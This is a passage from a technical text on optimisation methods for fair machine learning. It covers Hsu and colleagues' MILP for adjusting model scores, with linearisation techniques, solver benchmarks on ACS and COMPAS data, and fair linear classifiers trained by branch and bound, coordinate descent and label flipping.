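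The increase in error from ruling out randomisation is the difference between the best deterministic error and the best randomised error. In this example, it is 2 − 5/3, or a third of an error. For demographic parity or equal opportunity with group-wise thresholds, the increase is usually small if the score takes many values, because moving a threshold slightly can replace randomisation. It can be large if a few discrete features give many people the same score. Equalised odds may require randomisation even with a continuous score, so a designer who rules it out under that criterion should expect to lose more accuracy.

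## Adjusting the scores of a trained model

Hardt and colleagues' linear program and group-wise thresholds both produce yes-or-no decisions. Some systems need a fair score instead, for instance to rank candidates or to let different offices choose their own cut-offs. Hsu and colleagues at LinkedIn published a method for this case in 2022. It takes the scores of any trained model and looks for the smallest change that makes them satisfy demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together. Each criterion has a tolerance, because the impossibility results rule out satisfying all three exactly.

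Leaving the model unchanged may worsen the trade-off between accuracy and fairness only slightly. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, a 2023 comparison of more than 11,000 trained models on six datasets, found that post-processing the most accurate model could achieve any Pareto-optimal trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates, meaning one where neither can be improved without worsening the other. In theory, applying constraints during training should do at least as well as post-processing if the model can use all the features, as *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) argues for equalised odds.

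*Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (2025) points out that the best group-dependent adjustment under linear criteria can be found by solving an ordinary linear program. Hsu and colleagues' program needs integer variables only because it also includes predictive parity, which introduces ratios of unknowns.

### Moves between bins

The method sorts the scores into K bins, for example by quantiles, which put about the same number of people in each bin. Hsu and colleagues write B for the number of bins, but we use K because B is already a group in our examples. For each group g and each pair of bins, the program chooses x(g, b, c), the probability that a member of g whose score lies in bin b moves to bin c. Each group gets a K × K table of these probabilities, and each row gives the probabilities of moving from one bin to every bin, including staying in the same one.

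The program depends on the data only through counts of people. Let n(g, b) be the number of people from group g in bin b, and let n₊(g, b) and n₋(g, b) be the numbers with label 1 and label 0. Dropping b gives the group total, as in n(g). With 50 bins and two groups, there are 5,000 probabilities, however many people the data cover. By contrast, a MILP for a linear classifier needs a binary variable for every person.

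After the moves, the expected number of people from group g in bin c is

v(g, c) = Σ n(g, b) · x(g, b, c), summed over the starting bins b.

Define v₊(g, c) and v₋(g, c) in the same way from n₊ and n₋. All three are linear in the probabilities.

### The objective and the constraints

The program minimises the average distance that scores move:

Σ (n(g, b)/N) · |s(b) − s(c)| · x(g, b, c), summed over g, b and c,

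where N is the total number of people and s(b) is the midpoint of bin b. The distances are constants, so the objective is linear. It does not count errors, so an optimal solution here is the one that changes the scores least. Hsu and colleagues also considered maximising the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a random person with label 1 scores higher than a random person with label 0. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. That objective is quadratic, and they had more trouble finding good solutions with it.

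The constraints are:

- Moves out of each bin add up to 1: Σ x(g, b, c) = 1, summed over the destinations c, for every g and b.
- Most people are likely to stay: x(g, b, b) ≥ 1 − ξ.
- Nobody moves far: x(g, b, c) = 0 if b and c are w or more bins apart.
- Demographic parity: |v(A, c)/n(A) − v(B, c)/n(B)| ≤ ε for every bin c.
- Equalised odds: |v₊(A, c)/n₊(A) − v₊(B, c)/n₊(B)| ≤ ε for every bin c, and the same with v₋ and n₋.
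- Predictive parity: |v₊(A, c)/v(A, c) − v₊(B, c)/v(B, c)| ≤ ε for every bin c.
- Higher bins remain better: v₊(g, c)/v(g, c) ≤ v₊(g, c+1)/v(g, c+1) for every group and every pair of neighbouring bins.
- Every x lies between 0 and 1.

Each fairness criterion can have its own ε.

Two misprints in the paper need correcting before the program is implemented. The first constraint, (4b), should make the probabilities of moving out of each bin sum to 1, as the text explains. In both the preprint and the published version, it sums over the starting bins b, which makes the moves into each bin sum to 1 instead. With two bins, the printed formula would allow everyone in the first bin to stay with probability 1 and also move to the second with probability 0.5. In the preprint, the first denominator in the predictive parity constraint, (3), counts only people with label 1, so the ratio for the first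 group would always equal 1. The published version has the right denominator.

A smaller inconsistency is that the lower limit on the probability of staying is ξ in the text but 1 − ξ in the formula. Hsu and colleagues used a limit of 0.5 in their main experiments, so both readings agree there. They set w to 13, so a person could move at most 12 bins and 2,188 of the 5,000 probabilities could be nonzero.

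### What a tolerance per bin permits

These definitions differ from the ones for yes-or-no decisions because the tolerance applies to each bin separately. The two versions agree when there are two bins, one for rejection and one for acceptance. With 50 bins, each holds 2% of the population on average, so a tolerance of 0.03 is larger than the quantity it limits.

Suppose each of the top 25 bins holds 3.5% of group A and 0.5% of group B, and each of the bottom 25 bins holds the reverse. The two groups' shares differ by 0.03 in every bin, so the scores satisfy demographic parity at that tolerance. But an office that accepts everyone in the top 25 bins accepts 87.5% of A and 12.5% of B, a gap of 0.75. If half the people from each group in every bin have label 1, the scores also satisfy equalised odds and predictive parity by these definitions.

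Real scores are unlikely to be this extreme, but the example shows that the ε in this program is not comparable with an ε for decisions. To keep the gap in acceptance rates below 0.05 at every cut-off with 50 bins, a designer would need a tolerance of 0.002 per bin. It is better to limit the gap in the share of people in bin c or above, for every c. These constraints are also linear and no more numerous, and their tolerance directly limits the gap in acceptance rates at each cut-off.

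Before adjustment, the random forests that Hsu and colleagues used nearly satisfied demographic parity by the per-bin definition. On the test data for six ACS tasks, the largest gap in any bin ranged from 0.017 to 0.060 for demographic parity and from 0.13 to 0.37 for predictive parity. Meeting a tolerance of 0.03 on all criteria therefore mostly requires changing the ratios, which are the non-convex part of the problem.

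### Fewer products

Clearing the fractions in predictive parity produces terms such as v₊(A, c) · v(B, c). Each factor is a sum over K starting bins, so each bin has on the order of K² products of probabilities and the whole program has on the order of K³. With 50 bins, there are about 125,000 products before the limit on distance removes some.

Hsu and colleagues avoid most of these products by giving the ratio its own variable. Let t(g, c) be the share of people with label 1 in bin c after the moves, and require

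t(g, c) · v(g, c) = v₊(g, c).

Predictive parity becomes |t(A, c) − t(B, c)| ≤ ε and the ordering constraint becomes t(g, c) ≤ t(g, c+1), both of which are linear. The only products left are the 100 t · v terms, one for each group and bin. Their number grows in proportion to K instead of K³.

Consider a single group with only two bins. Each bin holds 100 people, of whom 60 have label 1 in the upper bin and 20 in the lower. Let p be the probability of staying in the upper bin and q the probability of moving up from the lower one. Then the upper bin ends with

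- v = 100p + 100q people
- v₊ = 60p + 20q people with label 1.

If p = 0.65 and q = 0.15, then v = 80, v₊ = 42 and t = 0.525. The share t is a weighted average of the original shares, 0.6 and 0.2, so no choice of p and q can raise it above 0.6. Any adjustment that moves people between bins at random has this kind of limit, because it can dilute a bin but cannot pick out its qualified members.

### Tighter bounds from fractional programs

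The next step replaces each product with linear terms, which requires upper and lower bounds on t and v. Tight bounds make the resulting program easier to solve, for the same reason that a small M does.

To bound v, the method drops the ratio constraints and solves two ordinary linear programs to find the smallest and largest v that the remaining constraints allow. In the two-bin example, if everyone stays with probability at least 0.5, then p is between 0.5 and 1 and q is between 0 and 0.5, so v lies between 50 and 150.

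Bounding t means minimising and maximising the fraction (60p + 20q)/(100p + 100q), which is not linear in p and q. The 1962 Charnes–Cooper transformation removes the denominator by rescaling the variables. Let φ = 1/(100p + 100q), P = pφ and Q = qφ. The fraction becomes 60P + 20Q, and the definition of φ becomes 100P + 100Q = 1. Multiplying the limits on p and q by φ gives 0.5φ ≤ P ≤ φ and 0 ≤ Q ≤ 0.5φ. The objective and constraints are now linear in P, Q and φ, and solving the two linear programs shows that t lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

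For 50 bins and two groups, the method solves 400 of these small programs before the main search begins. If any of them has no solution, the full problem has none either, because each small program contains only some of the full problem's constraints.

### From a product to binary digits

We can now turn t · v into linear terms by writing one factor in binary. Since t lies between 0.4 and 0.6, write t = 0.4 + 0.2λ, where

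λ = z₁/2 + z₂/4 + z₃/8 + Δ.

Each z is a 0/1 variable, and the remainder Δ is between 0 and 1/8. Multiplying by v gives

t · v = 0.4v + 0.2(z₁v/2 + z₂v/4 + z₃v/8 + Δv).

The products z₁v, z₂v and z₃v each contain a binary variable, so linear inequalities can represent them exactly. Replace z₁v by a new variable u and require

- 50z₁ ≤ u ≤ 150z₁
- v − 150(1 − z₁) ≤ u ≤ v − 50(1 − z₁).

The first line forces u to be 0 when z₁ = 0, and the second forces u to equal v when z₁ = 1. These are big-M constraints in which the bounds on v serve as M.

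For t = 0.525 we have λ = 0.625, so z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, z₃ = 1 and Δ = 0. With v = 80, the right side is 0.4 × 80 + 0.2 × (40 + 10) = 42, which is the correct number of people with label 1.

The last product, Δv, still has two continuous factors, so Hsu and colleagues drop it. In the example, t can then take only eight values, from 0.4 to 0.575 in steps of 0.025. The choice p = 0.62 and q = 0.18 gives v = 80 and t = 0.51. The program would exclude this choice because 0.51 is not on that grid, even though it may be the best choice. The MILP is therefore an approximation. Its solutions satisfy the original constraints, apart from rounding, but its lower bound applies only to solutions on the grid.

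Andrade, Oliveira and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing the normalized multiparametric disaggregation technique for mixed-integer quadratic programming*, the paper from which Hsu and colleagues took this technique, keep the remainder. They replace Δv by a variable r that must satisfy four linear inequalities, known as the McCormick envelope:

- r ≥ 50Δ and r ≥ v/8 + 150Δ − 18.75
- r ≤ 150Δ and r ≤ v/8 + 50Δ − 6.25.

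For t = 0.51 and v = 80, Δ is 0.05 and the true value of r is 4. The inequalities allow any r from 2.5 to 6.25, so the program accepts a v₊ between 40.5 and 41.25 when the correct value is 40.8. This version is a true relaxation, so its lower bound is valid for the original problem, but its solutions may slightly violate that problem's constraints.

With enough digits, the two versions are almost the same. Hsu and colleagues set a precision of 0.00001, which takes 17 binary digits. Expanding one factor of each product then requires 1,700 binary variables for 100 products. The paper describes expanding both factors, which would double that number, but expanding one is enough. At this precision, the error from dropping the remainder is far smaller than the sampling error in the counts. Rounding in the solver may matter more. The documentation for *QuadraticToBinary.jl*, the package that Hsu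 and colleagues used, warns that high precision can cause numerical difficulties and suggests tightening the solver's tolerances to 10⁻⁹.

Using binary instead of decimal digits also helps. For a precision of about 0.001, the original decimal version needs 30 binary variables per factor, while Andrade and colleagues' binary version needs 10. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, the decimal version solved 66 of 135 test problems and the binary version solved 84. Adding digits only to the variables with the largest product errors raised this to 86.

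### Spatial branch and bound

A solver can also handle the products without binary digits by using spatial branch and bound. This works like ordinary branch and bound, which fixes whole-number variables, but it also splits the ranges of continuous ones.

1. Replace every product by its McCormick envelope over the full ranges of its factors, and solve the resulting linear program to get a bound.
2. Check the products in the solution. If they are all correct, the solution is permitted and the branch is finished.
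3. If a product is wrong, split the range of one of its factors in two. Each half has a tighter envelope.
4. Discard branches and repeat, as in ordinary branch and bound.

In the two-bin example, t ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and v from 50 to 150. At t = 0.5 and v = 100, the product is 50 and the envelope allows values between 45 and 55. This error of 5 is the largest possible and equals a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths. Splitting the range of t at 0.5 halves the largest error to 2.5. Without the tightened bounds, t would range from 0 to 1 and v from 0 to 200, and the largest error before any split would be 50. The fractional programs are therefore as useful here as for the MILP.

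Each split has the same effect on the error as one more binary digit. The binary expansion fixes the precision everywhere in advance, while the spatial method refines a range only where the current solution needs it. The spatial method also keeps the products explicit, so the solver can use cutting planes designed for them.

Hsu and colleagues also tried the spatial solver in Gurobi and found that it worked very well, sometimes better than both the MILP and the local solver. They chose the MILP because more open-source software could solve it and because they expected it to benefit more from their reformulation. They report no numbers for the spatial solver.

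Evidence from other problems favours a spatial solver when the designer has a commercial licence. Beach, Burlacu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancements of Discretization Approaches for Non-Convex Mixed-Integer Quadratically Constraint Quadratic Programming*, tested 60 problems with products of variables, none of them about fairness. Gurobi's spatial solver gave the best bound on roughly 90% of them, against just over half for two MILP relaxations at their finest setting. It took 21 seconds on average, while the relaxations took about 28 and 42 minutes. There were exceptions, including one problem that a MILP relaxation solved in under five minutes while Gurobi still had a gap of more than 5% after eight hours.

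Andrade and colleagues also compared their method with Couenne, an open-source spatial solver, on eight problems with very many products. Their method had the smaller gap on all eight, but every gap was still above 160% after an hour, so neither was close to proving optimality. For the fairness program, which has only 100 products, it seems sensible to give Gurobi the version with t and v directly and to use binary digits when only a linear solver is available.

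### Gurobi against IPOPT

Hsu and colleagues compared their MILP, solved by Gurobi, with IPOPT, an open-source interior-point solver that looks for a local optimum of the original problem. They used six ACS tasks with 2020 data from California, Oregon and Washington, a heart disease dataset, and COMPAS. In each trial they trained a random forest on 60% of the data and adjusted its scores on the same 60%. They ran ten trials per dataset, with 50 bins, a tolerance of 0.03 for every criterion, and a limit of 600 seconds on a laptop.

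These are the averages. IPOPT produces no lower bound, so its gap uses the bound from the MILP.

| Dataset | Objective: IPOPT | Objective: MILP | Gap: IPOPT | Gap: MILP | AUC: IPOPT | AUC: MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Travel | 2.394 | 2.386 | 2.6% | 2.2% | 0.773 | 0.773 |
| ACS Poverty | 2.069 | 2.053 | 3.8% | 3.0% | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| ACS Insurance | 0.977 | 0.960 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 0.741 | 0.741 |
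| ACS Mobility | 2.458 | 2.378 | 5.4% | 2.2% | 0.797 | 0.797 |
| ACS Income | 2.081 | 1.968 | 15.1% | 10.6% | 0.904 | 0.904 |
| Heart Disease | 1.887 | 1.304 | 26.4% | 3.8% | 0.830 | 0.863 |
| COMPAS | 7.455 | 3.130 | 62.9% | 17.1% | 0.514 | 0.738 |
| ACS Coverage | 8.936 | 1.967 | 79.7% | 7.9% | 0.542 | 0.815 |

(The objective as printed cannot exceed 1 for scores between 0 and 1, so these values must be in other units, perhaps percentage points. The gaps are ratios and do not depend on the units.)

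The MILP had the better average on every dataset. On seven of the eight, it did better in all ten trials, which gave a p-value of 0.001, the lowest possible in the one-sided test used. But some of the improvements were small. The MILP reduced the average movement of scores by 0.3% on ACS Travel and by 5% on ACS Income. On five datasets, the two AUCs differed by at most 0.0003, so the local solver would have been almost as good a choice for those tasks.

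The largest differences, on COMPAS and ACS Coverage, arose instead because IPOPT often failed to converge within ten minutes, and the scores it returned in those cases heavily violated predictive parity. Its AUC of 0.514 on COMPAS is close to chance. Comparing a working solution with a failed run shows little about how good a local optimum would have been. Hsu and colleagues suspect that large initial gaps in predictive parity caused numerical problems, but they did not establish this. Heart Disease is a better example of a real advantage because they report no convergence failures there, and the global solution had 31% less movement and an AUC 0.033 higher.

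The test also somewhat favored the MILP, which had the substitution and the tightened bounds, while IPOPT received the original problem. A local solver could use the same substitution, and removing most of the products might have helped IPOPT converge. Hsu and colleagues report results for only one local solver and do not mention restarts. The experiment shows that one local solver, used in one way, can fail badly on this problem, but not how often a well-prepared local method would fail.

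The MILP did not prove optimality either. Its average optimality gaps after ten minutes ranged from 1.7% to 17.1%, and on COMPAS a solution with a sixth less movement might still exist. Hsu and colleagues describe the MILP as solvable to global optimality in their preprint, but claim only near-optimality in practice in the published version. They also acknowledge that a free solver might do worse in the same ten minutes.

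I think the bound is the most useful result of this experiment. On ACS Travel, it shows that no adjustment on the grid can reduce IPOPT's average movement by more than about 2.6%, which is a good reason to accept the local answer. IPOPT alone could not have shown this. On COMPAS, the bound shows that something has gone wrong, though a check of the constraints would also have caught the problem.

### The number of bins

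More bins preserve more detail in the scores but add variables, and they leave fewer people in each bin to estimate its share of positive labels. Hsu and colleagues varied the number on the ACS Income task for the whole United States, with more than 500,000 people in the training set:

| Bins | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality gap | 14.8% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
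| AUC | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.874 | 0.874 | 0.874 | 0.874 | 0.874 | 0.874 |

The gap was largest for the smallest program. Hsu and colleagues suggest that good solutions are harder to find with fewer bins because the solver has less freedom to satisfy the same tolerances. This pattern comes from a single split of one dataset and may not hold elsewhere. Still, the gap with 50 bins was much smaller than the 10.6% average on the three western states, which confirms that half a million people are no obstacle.

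The experiment also shows how much the fairness measure depends on the bins. To compare the results, Hsu and colleagues sorted all the adjusted scores into 100 new bins. The worst gap in predictive parity was then between 0.13 and 0.17, however many bins the program had used. They caution that the method was not designed for evaluation on a different set of bins. But users may well choose cut-offs that do not match the bins, and the program's guarantees do not cover those.

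### Mapping the trade-offs

A designer rarely knows the right tolerances in advance, so Hsu and colleagues propose solving the problem for many combinations of tolerances and keeping the results that no other result beats on every measure. They tried seven values for each of the three tolerances, or 343 combinations. At ten minutes per combination, the MILP would have taken 57 hours, so they used IPOPT.

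In their example, the ACS Insurance task, a designer starting from an AUC of 0.7434 and a predictive parity gap of 0.0123 could reduce the gap to 0.0067 by giving up 0.0012 of AUC. They found no suitable point for other trade-offs, such as giving up AUC for a smaller demographic parity gap. These trade-offs may still be possible, because the search used a local solver, which can miss solutions.

They also suggest using such maps to choose between models. After discarding results with too low an AUC, the designer would prefer the model that can bring all three gaps closest to zero. Closeness is the straight-line distance from the point where all three gaps are zero, so a gap of 0.01 counts the same in every criterion. If a mistake in the map could change the choice of model, it would be worth running the MILP on the few points that affect that choice, with IPOPT's answers as warm starts.

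### Group membership and random moves

The program gives each group its own table of moves, so the system must know a person's group whenever it adjusts a score. Two people with the same original score may receive different adjusted scores because they belong to different groups. If the law or a lack of data rules out using a person's group, a designer could require both groups to use the same table. The added constraints would be linear, but the program could then reduce the gaps only by making everyone's scores less informative.

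Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, use predicted group membership instead. Their method estimates the probability that a person belongs to each group and uses these estimates to correct the model's predictions, with parameters from a linear program. It guarantees fairness if the group predictions are multicalibrated, which roughly means that they are right on average within many overlapping subsets of people. The method covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, which are all linear criteria, whereas predictive parity would bring back the ratios.

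The moves are also random, so two people from the same group with the same score may end up in different bins, which raises the objections to lotteries described earlier. The constraints reduce this problem by keeping at least half the people in each bin in place on average and by moving nobody more than 12 bins.

Hsu and colleagues offer two refinements. The first keeps the draw but preserves each person's relative position within the bin. Someone with a score of 0.43 who moves from the 0.4–0.5 bin to the 0.6–0.7 bin receives 0.63. People who make the same move therefore keep their order.

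The second refinement removes chance by giving each person the average of the scores they might have drawn. People in the same position then get the same score, but the fairness guarantee no longer applies, because the constraints limit how many people land in each bin and averaging changes those numbers. For example, if the program leaves half the people at 0.4 and moves the other half to 0.6, averaging puts all of them at 0.5, in a bin that the program may have counted as empty. A designer who prefers the deterministic version should recompute all the gaps before using it.

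### Comparisons with other methods

Hsu and colleagues compared their method with an earlier post-processing rule by Pleiss and others, which uses randomisation to keep scores calibrated while relaxing equalised odds. On test data for the ACS Poverty task, the new method had a higher AUC (0.831 against 0.815) and smaller gaps in all three criteria. The difference was largest for predictive parity, where the worst gap was 0.155 against 0.415. However, the unadjusted random forest had a gap of 0.147, so the new method did not improve on the original model by that measure.

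An independent test came out much worse. Jiang and Dobriban trained a neural network on COMPAS and asked several methods to keep the gaps in acceptance rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and precision within 0.05. They measured the results on test data, averaged over 50 random splits:

| Method | Accuracy | Acceptance gap | True positive gap | False positive gap | Precision gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
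| No adjustment | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Hsu and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Jiang and Dobriban | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Best possible with test labels | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Hsu and colleagues' method lost five percentage points of accuracy and gained almost no fairness. Jiang and Dobriban attribute this to the method implicitly fixing each group's threshold at the median of that group's scores, which may exclude the best adjustment. This does not fully explain the result, because thresholds at the group medians would accept about half of each group, so the acceptance gap should have been small from the start. Also, with two bins, demographic parity is a linear constraint, so any solution that satisfied the program would have had a gap of at most 0.05 on the data used to fit it. Sampling error is unlikely to have raised that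 gap to 0.26.

Such a gap could arise in a run with many bins, because the tolerance would then apply to each bin separately, or in a run where the solver found no feasible solution and returned something else. The test is a good reason to check the adjusted decisions at the actual cut-off, but it is weak evidence against the optimisation.

Jiang and Dobriban show with their own method that yes-or-no decisions do not need a MILP. Each threshold gives a group one pair of true and false positive rates, and randomising between thresholds can reach any point in the convex hull of these pairs. Choosing one point for each group takes one small linear program for each target precision on the grid described earlier. A final step randomises some decisions to match the chosen rates. On COMPAS, this changed about 6% of the original decisions.

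That approach becomes impractical for scores with many bins, because each bin needs its own target share of positive labels. With 50 bins and 20 possible targets for each, there are about 5 × 10¹⁶ combinations even if the targets can't decrease from one bin to the next. A MILP or spatial solver can discard most of them without solving a linear program for each.

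## Linear classifiers: one binary variable per person

The program for training a linear classifier needs a 0/1 variable and two big-M constraints for each person, so it grows with the number of people. The program for adjusting scores has the advantage of staying the same size.

Logistic regression and least squares need a binary variable for each person only because of the fairness constraint. Without it, the problem is convex, because both methods compute loss from the scores rather than from yes-or-no decisions. The constraint puts everyone's decision in the same inequality, so the solver cannot determine the decisions one at a time.

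Deza and colleagues study exact training for both kinds of model. Their programs use a squared or logistic loss, so they are mixed-integer but not linear. As a rule of thumb, according to Justin and colleagues, such programs are significantly harder to solve with current solvers than MILPs.

### A bound that ignores fairness

Suppose the solver drops the requirement that each z be 0 or 1 and sets every z to 1/2. Every group then has an acceptance rate of 0.5, so every gap between groups is zero. The big-M constraints allow this for any score between −M/2 and M/2. If M is large enough, the most accurate model therefore satisfies the relaxation with a measured gap of zero, however unfair its actual decisions are.

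Deza and colleagues conclude that the first lower bound is never higher than the loss of a model trained without regard to fairness. This was true of the eight applicants, whose first bound was one error. If the objective includes a penalty of λ times the gap, the bound leaves out the whole penalty, so it gets weaker as the designer puts more weight on fairness.

Deza and colleagues prove that we cannot fix this with tighter constraints linking each score to its decision, because none exist unless we can assume a small M. With a threshold of 0, for example, a person with a score of 100 should be accepted, but a convex relaxation must also permit an acceptance value of 0.001. This point is the average of 999 rejections at a score of 0 and one acceptance at a score of 100,000, and a convex relaxation includes every average of permitted points.

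### Putting the loss into the formulation

A score of 100,000 would have an enormous squared loss, even with a weight of one in a thousand. The stronger formulation uses this by treating a fractional z as a mixture of a rejection and an acceptance and taking the weighted average of their losses.

With a single threshold b, let v₀ be the score in the rejected part and v₁ the score in the accepted part. The person's score is (1 − z)v₀ + zv₁, where v₀ ≤ b and v₁ ≥ b, and the recorded loss must be at least

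(1 − z) · loss(v₀) + z · loss(v₁).

This contains products of unknowns, but giving zv₁ and (1 − z)v₀ their own variables makes the constraint convex.

Suppose a person's target is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5. Rejecting this person requires a score of at most 0.5, which gives a squared loss of at least 0.3² = 0.09. The plain formulation allows z = 1/2 with a score of 0.8 and no loss. The stronger one requires half of the person to have a score of at most 0.5, so the loss is at least 0.045, half the minimum for a full rejection.

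With several thresholds, the formulation splits the score into one part for each interval between them. Deza and colleagues prove that this formulation gives the convex hull for one person, so no tighter convex description exists for people considered separately. The remaining weakness comes from combining people, because their scores all depend on the same coefficients.

For least squares, the new constraints replace the big-M constraints altogether. Logistic regression still needs the big-M constraints, because its loss is close to zero for any score far on the correct side of the threshold, but the new constraints still improve the bound.

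### Exact search on up to 100 people

Deza and colleagues compared the two formulations on synthetic least-squares problems with ten features and 15, 30, 50 or 100 people, a quarter of them in the protected group. The penalty was λ times the largest demographic parity gap at any of 41 thresholds. They generated five datasets of each size and gave Gurobi an hour for each problem. The averages for three of the ten values of λ, and for all ten together, were:

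| Fairness weight λ | Plain: first gap | Plain: final gap | Plain: seconds | Stronger: first gap | Stronger: final gap | Stronger: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 45.3% | 2.1% | 487 | 1.9% | 0.0% | 252 |
| 0.10 | 83.4% | 47.4% | 3,196 | 16.0% | 4.6% | 1,803 |
| 0.50 | 91.7% | 73.6% | 3,600 | 45.5% | 12.7% | 1,611 |
| All ten | 76.9% | 36.6% | 2,588 | 16.9% | 4.9% | 1,310 |

(The first gap compares the bound before branching with the best solution known from any method.)

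The stronger relaxation took a quarter of a second on average, and its initial gap was less than half the plain version's final gap. It also reduced the average number of nodes from 26 million to 0.9 million. At λ = 0.5, the plain version's average time equaled the time limit, so it cannot have finished any of the 20 problems, including those with only 15 people.

Even with the stronger formulation, Deza and colleagues call problems with more than 100 people in the training data "a daunting task". With 41 thresholds, 100 people require 4,100 binary variables. The problem is much smaller for a classifier with one threshold. Deza and colleagues tested logistic regression with fairness measured at a single threshold on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs in which the task is to predict who is smiling. The training set had 500 people, with two binary variables each, and branch and bound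 solved these problems to optimality within a few minutes.

The data and the loss also differ between the two experiments, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to the number of thresholds. But the limit of about 100 people does not apply to every fair linear classifier. A designer who needs fairness at only one cut-off should try an exact method on much more data before ruling it out.

### Coordinate descent as a rival

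For larger problems, Deza and colleagues offer two faster methods. One solves the stronger relaxation and uses the resulting coefficients as the model. The other, coordinate descent, starts from a given model and improves one coefficient at a time.

If we vary one coefficient and hold the others fixed, the fairness gap can change only when a person's score crosses a threshold. Between these crossings only the loss changes, and it is convex. The best value is therefore either the one that minimises the loss alone or one of the crossing points. With 1,000 people and 41 thresholds, there are at most 41,000 crossing points, and the algorithm checks them all.

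These steps can jump across regions where the objective is worse. For the eight applicants, a similar step would compare all nine ways to place the threshold, so unlike the earlier local search, it would not get stuck after accepting one person. Coordinate descent can still stop too early when an improvement requires changing two coefficients together.

Deza and colleagues ran it from three starting points on the same synthetic problems: the relaxation's solution, the most accurate model, and a model with every coefficient at zero, which is trivially fair. They measured each result against the best lower bound known:

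| Fairness weight λ | Relaxation alone | Descent from zero | Descent from most accurate | Descent from relaxation | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.9% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.10 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 21.7% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| 0.50 | 56.2% | 65.4% | 44.2% | 36.5% | 12.7% |
| All ten | 29.8% | 26.7% | 19.4% | 15.1% | 4.9% |

Coordinate descent took about two seconds. At the lowest fairness weight, its best version came within about 2% of the optimum, which makes an exact search hard to justify. At the highest weight, the comparison is less direct because branch and bound also had an optimality gap, but these averages imply that coordinate descent's objective was roughly 37% higher than branch and bound's. In these small experiments, exact search also produced better models on new data, particularly when fairness mattered more than accuracy.

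On larger datasets, the choice is between the faster methods, the relaxation and coordinate descent. Deza and colleagues compared both with a version of the reductions approach for regression, which produces a randomised model. On the Law School data, with 20,649 students and grades as the target, training took an average of 56 seconds for the relaxation, 628 for coordinate descent and 1,417 for the reduction. The relaxation was competitive with the reduction in accuracy and fairness, but below some level of unfairness, tightening the limit no longer changed the relaxation's model. Coordinate descent could reduce unfairness further. It is therefore a practical method for a designer with a strict limit on unfairness and data on thousands of people, but it gives no proof that its answer is close to the best.

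### Scores that people can add up by hand

The scoring systems of Yang and colleagues restrict the coefficients to small whole numbers. Doctors use such scores at the bedside, where they may not have a computer, to judge quickly how ill a patient is. The usual way to build one is to fit a regression and round its coefficients.

Rounding a model's weights can undo a fairness constraint. Suppose a model has two yes-or-no features, a and b, and flags a patient for urgent treatment if 1.4a + 0.6b is at least 1. It flags everyone with a but nobody with only b. Rounding the weights to whole numbers changes the rule to a + b ≥ 1, which also flags patients with only b. If b is more common in one group, a model that satisfied demographic parity before rounding may violate it afterwards. Yang and colleagues avoid this by choosing whole-number weights within the program, so the fairness terms apply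 to the score doctors will use.

Restricting the weights to whole numbers leaves a finite but still large set of classifiers. If a score uses five of 77 features, and the weights and intercept range from −10 to 10, there are about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ possibilities. The restriction also doesn't reduce the number of binary variables, because there is still one per person.

Yes-or-no features can reduce the number of binary variables. A deterministic classifier must give the same answer to everyone with identical features, so it can represent them all with a single variable whose coefficients are the number of these people in each group with each label. Five such features allow only 32 combinations, so 32 decision variables would be enough for half a million people. This works well if an expert has already chosen the features. If the program has to choose five out of 77, nearly every patient may have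 a different combination of the 77, so merging removes few variables.

### Changing the training data

Another approach is to change the data and then use an ordinary training method. Ye and Xie (2020), whom Deza and colleagues cite for mixed-integer work on fair support vector machines, select an unbiased subset of the data. In *Interpretable algorithmic fairness in structured and unstructured data*, Bandi, Bertsimas and colleagues (2024) keep every case but flip some labels during training.

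In this method, zᵢ equals 1 if the program flips person i's label. The designer chooses a target gap between the groups' base rates, which determines the number of flips. For the eight applicants and a target gap of zero, the method changes one label in group A from 1 to 0 and one in group B from 0 to 1, so both base rates become 0.5. The method looks for the flips and the model that together give the lowest loss.

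Equal base rates in the training labels do not guarantee equal acceptance rates. Suppose we flip the labels of the applicants with x = 6 and x = 5. Accepting the top two, the top four or the top six now makes two errors on the changed labels, and no permitted choice of flips allows fewer. But accepting the top two or the top four leaves a gap of 0.5 in acceptance rates, while accepting the top six leaves no gap.

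The algorithm alternates between improving the model and updating the flips z by gradient steps. These steps make the flips fractional, so after each pass through the data a MILP finds the nearest set of whole-number flips with the required total in each group. Bandi and colleagues report that this took less than ten seconds for up to 10,000 cases and 45 seconds for 150,000, but they doubt that it would scale to a million.

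In its basic form, this step needs only sorting, not a MILP, because flipping the cases with the largest fractional values in each group gives the nearest permitted set. A computer can sort a million numbers in seconds. An integer solver becomes useful when the designer adds other constraints, such as a limit on how far the average admission test score may shift among people with positive labels.

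The MILP's optimality guarantee also applies only to this step. Bandi and colleagues prove that the whole algorithm, with some modifications, converges to a stationary point, which need not be a global optimum. They also give exact programs for logistic regression and support vector machines, but consider them intractable for datasets with thousands of data points.

Their results for logistic regression on test data, without the extra constraints, were:

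| Dataset | Training cases | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: flipping | Acceptance gap: ordinary | Acceptance gap: flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | 14,569 | 0.886 | 0.890 | 0.299 | 0.011 |
| Communities and Crime | 1,594 | 0.779 | 0.678 | 0.296 | 0.093 |
| COMPAS | 4,933 | 0.652 | 0.659 | 0.141 | 0.098 |
| German credit | 800 | 0.732 | 0.721 | 0.035 | 0.006 |

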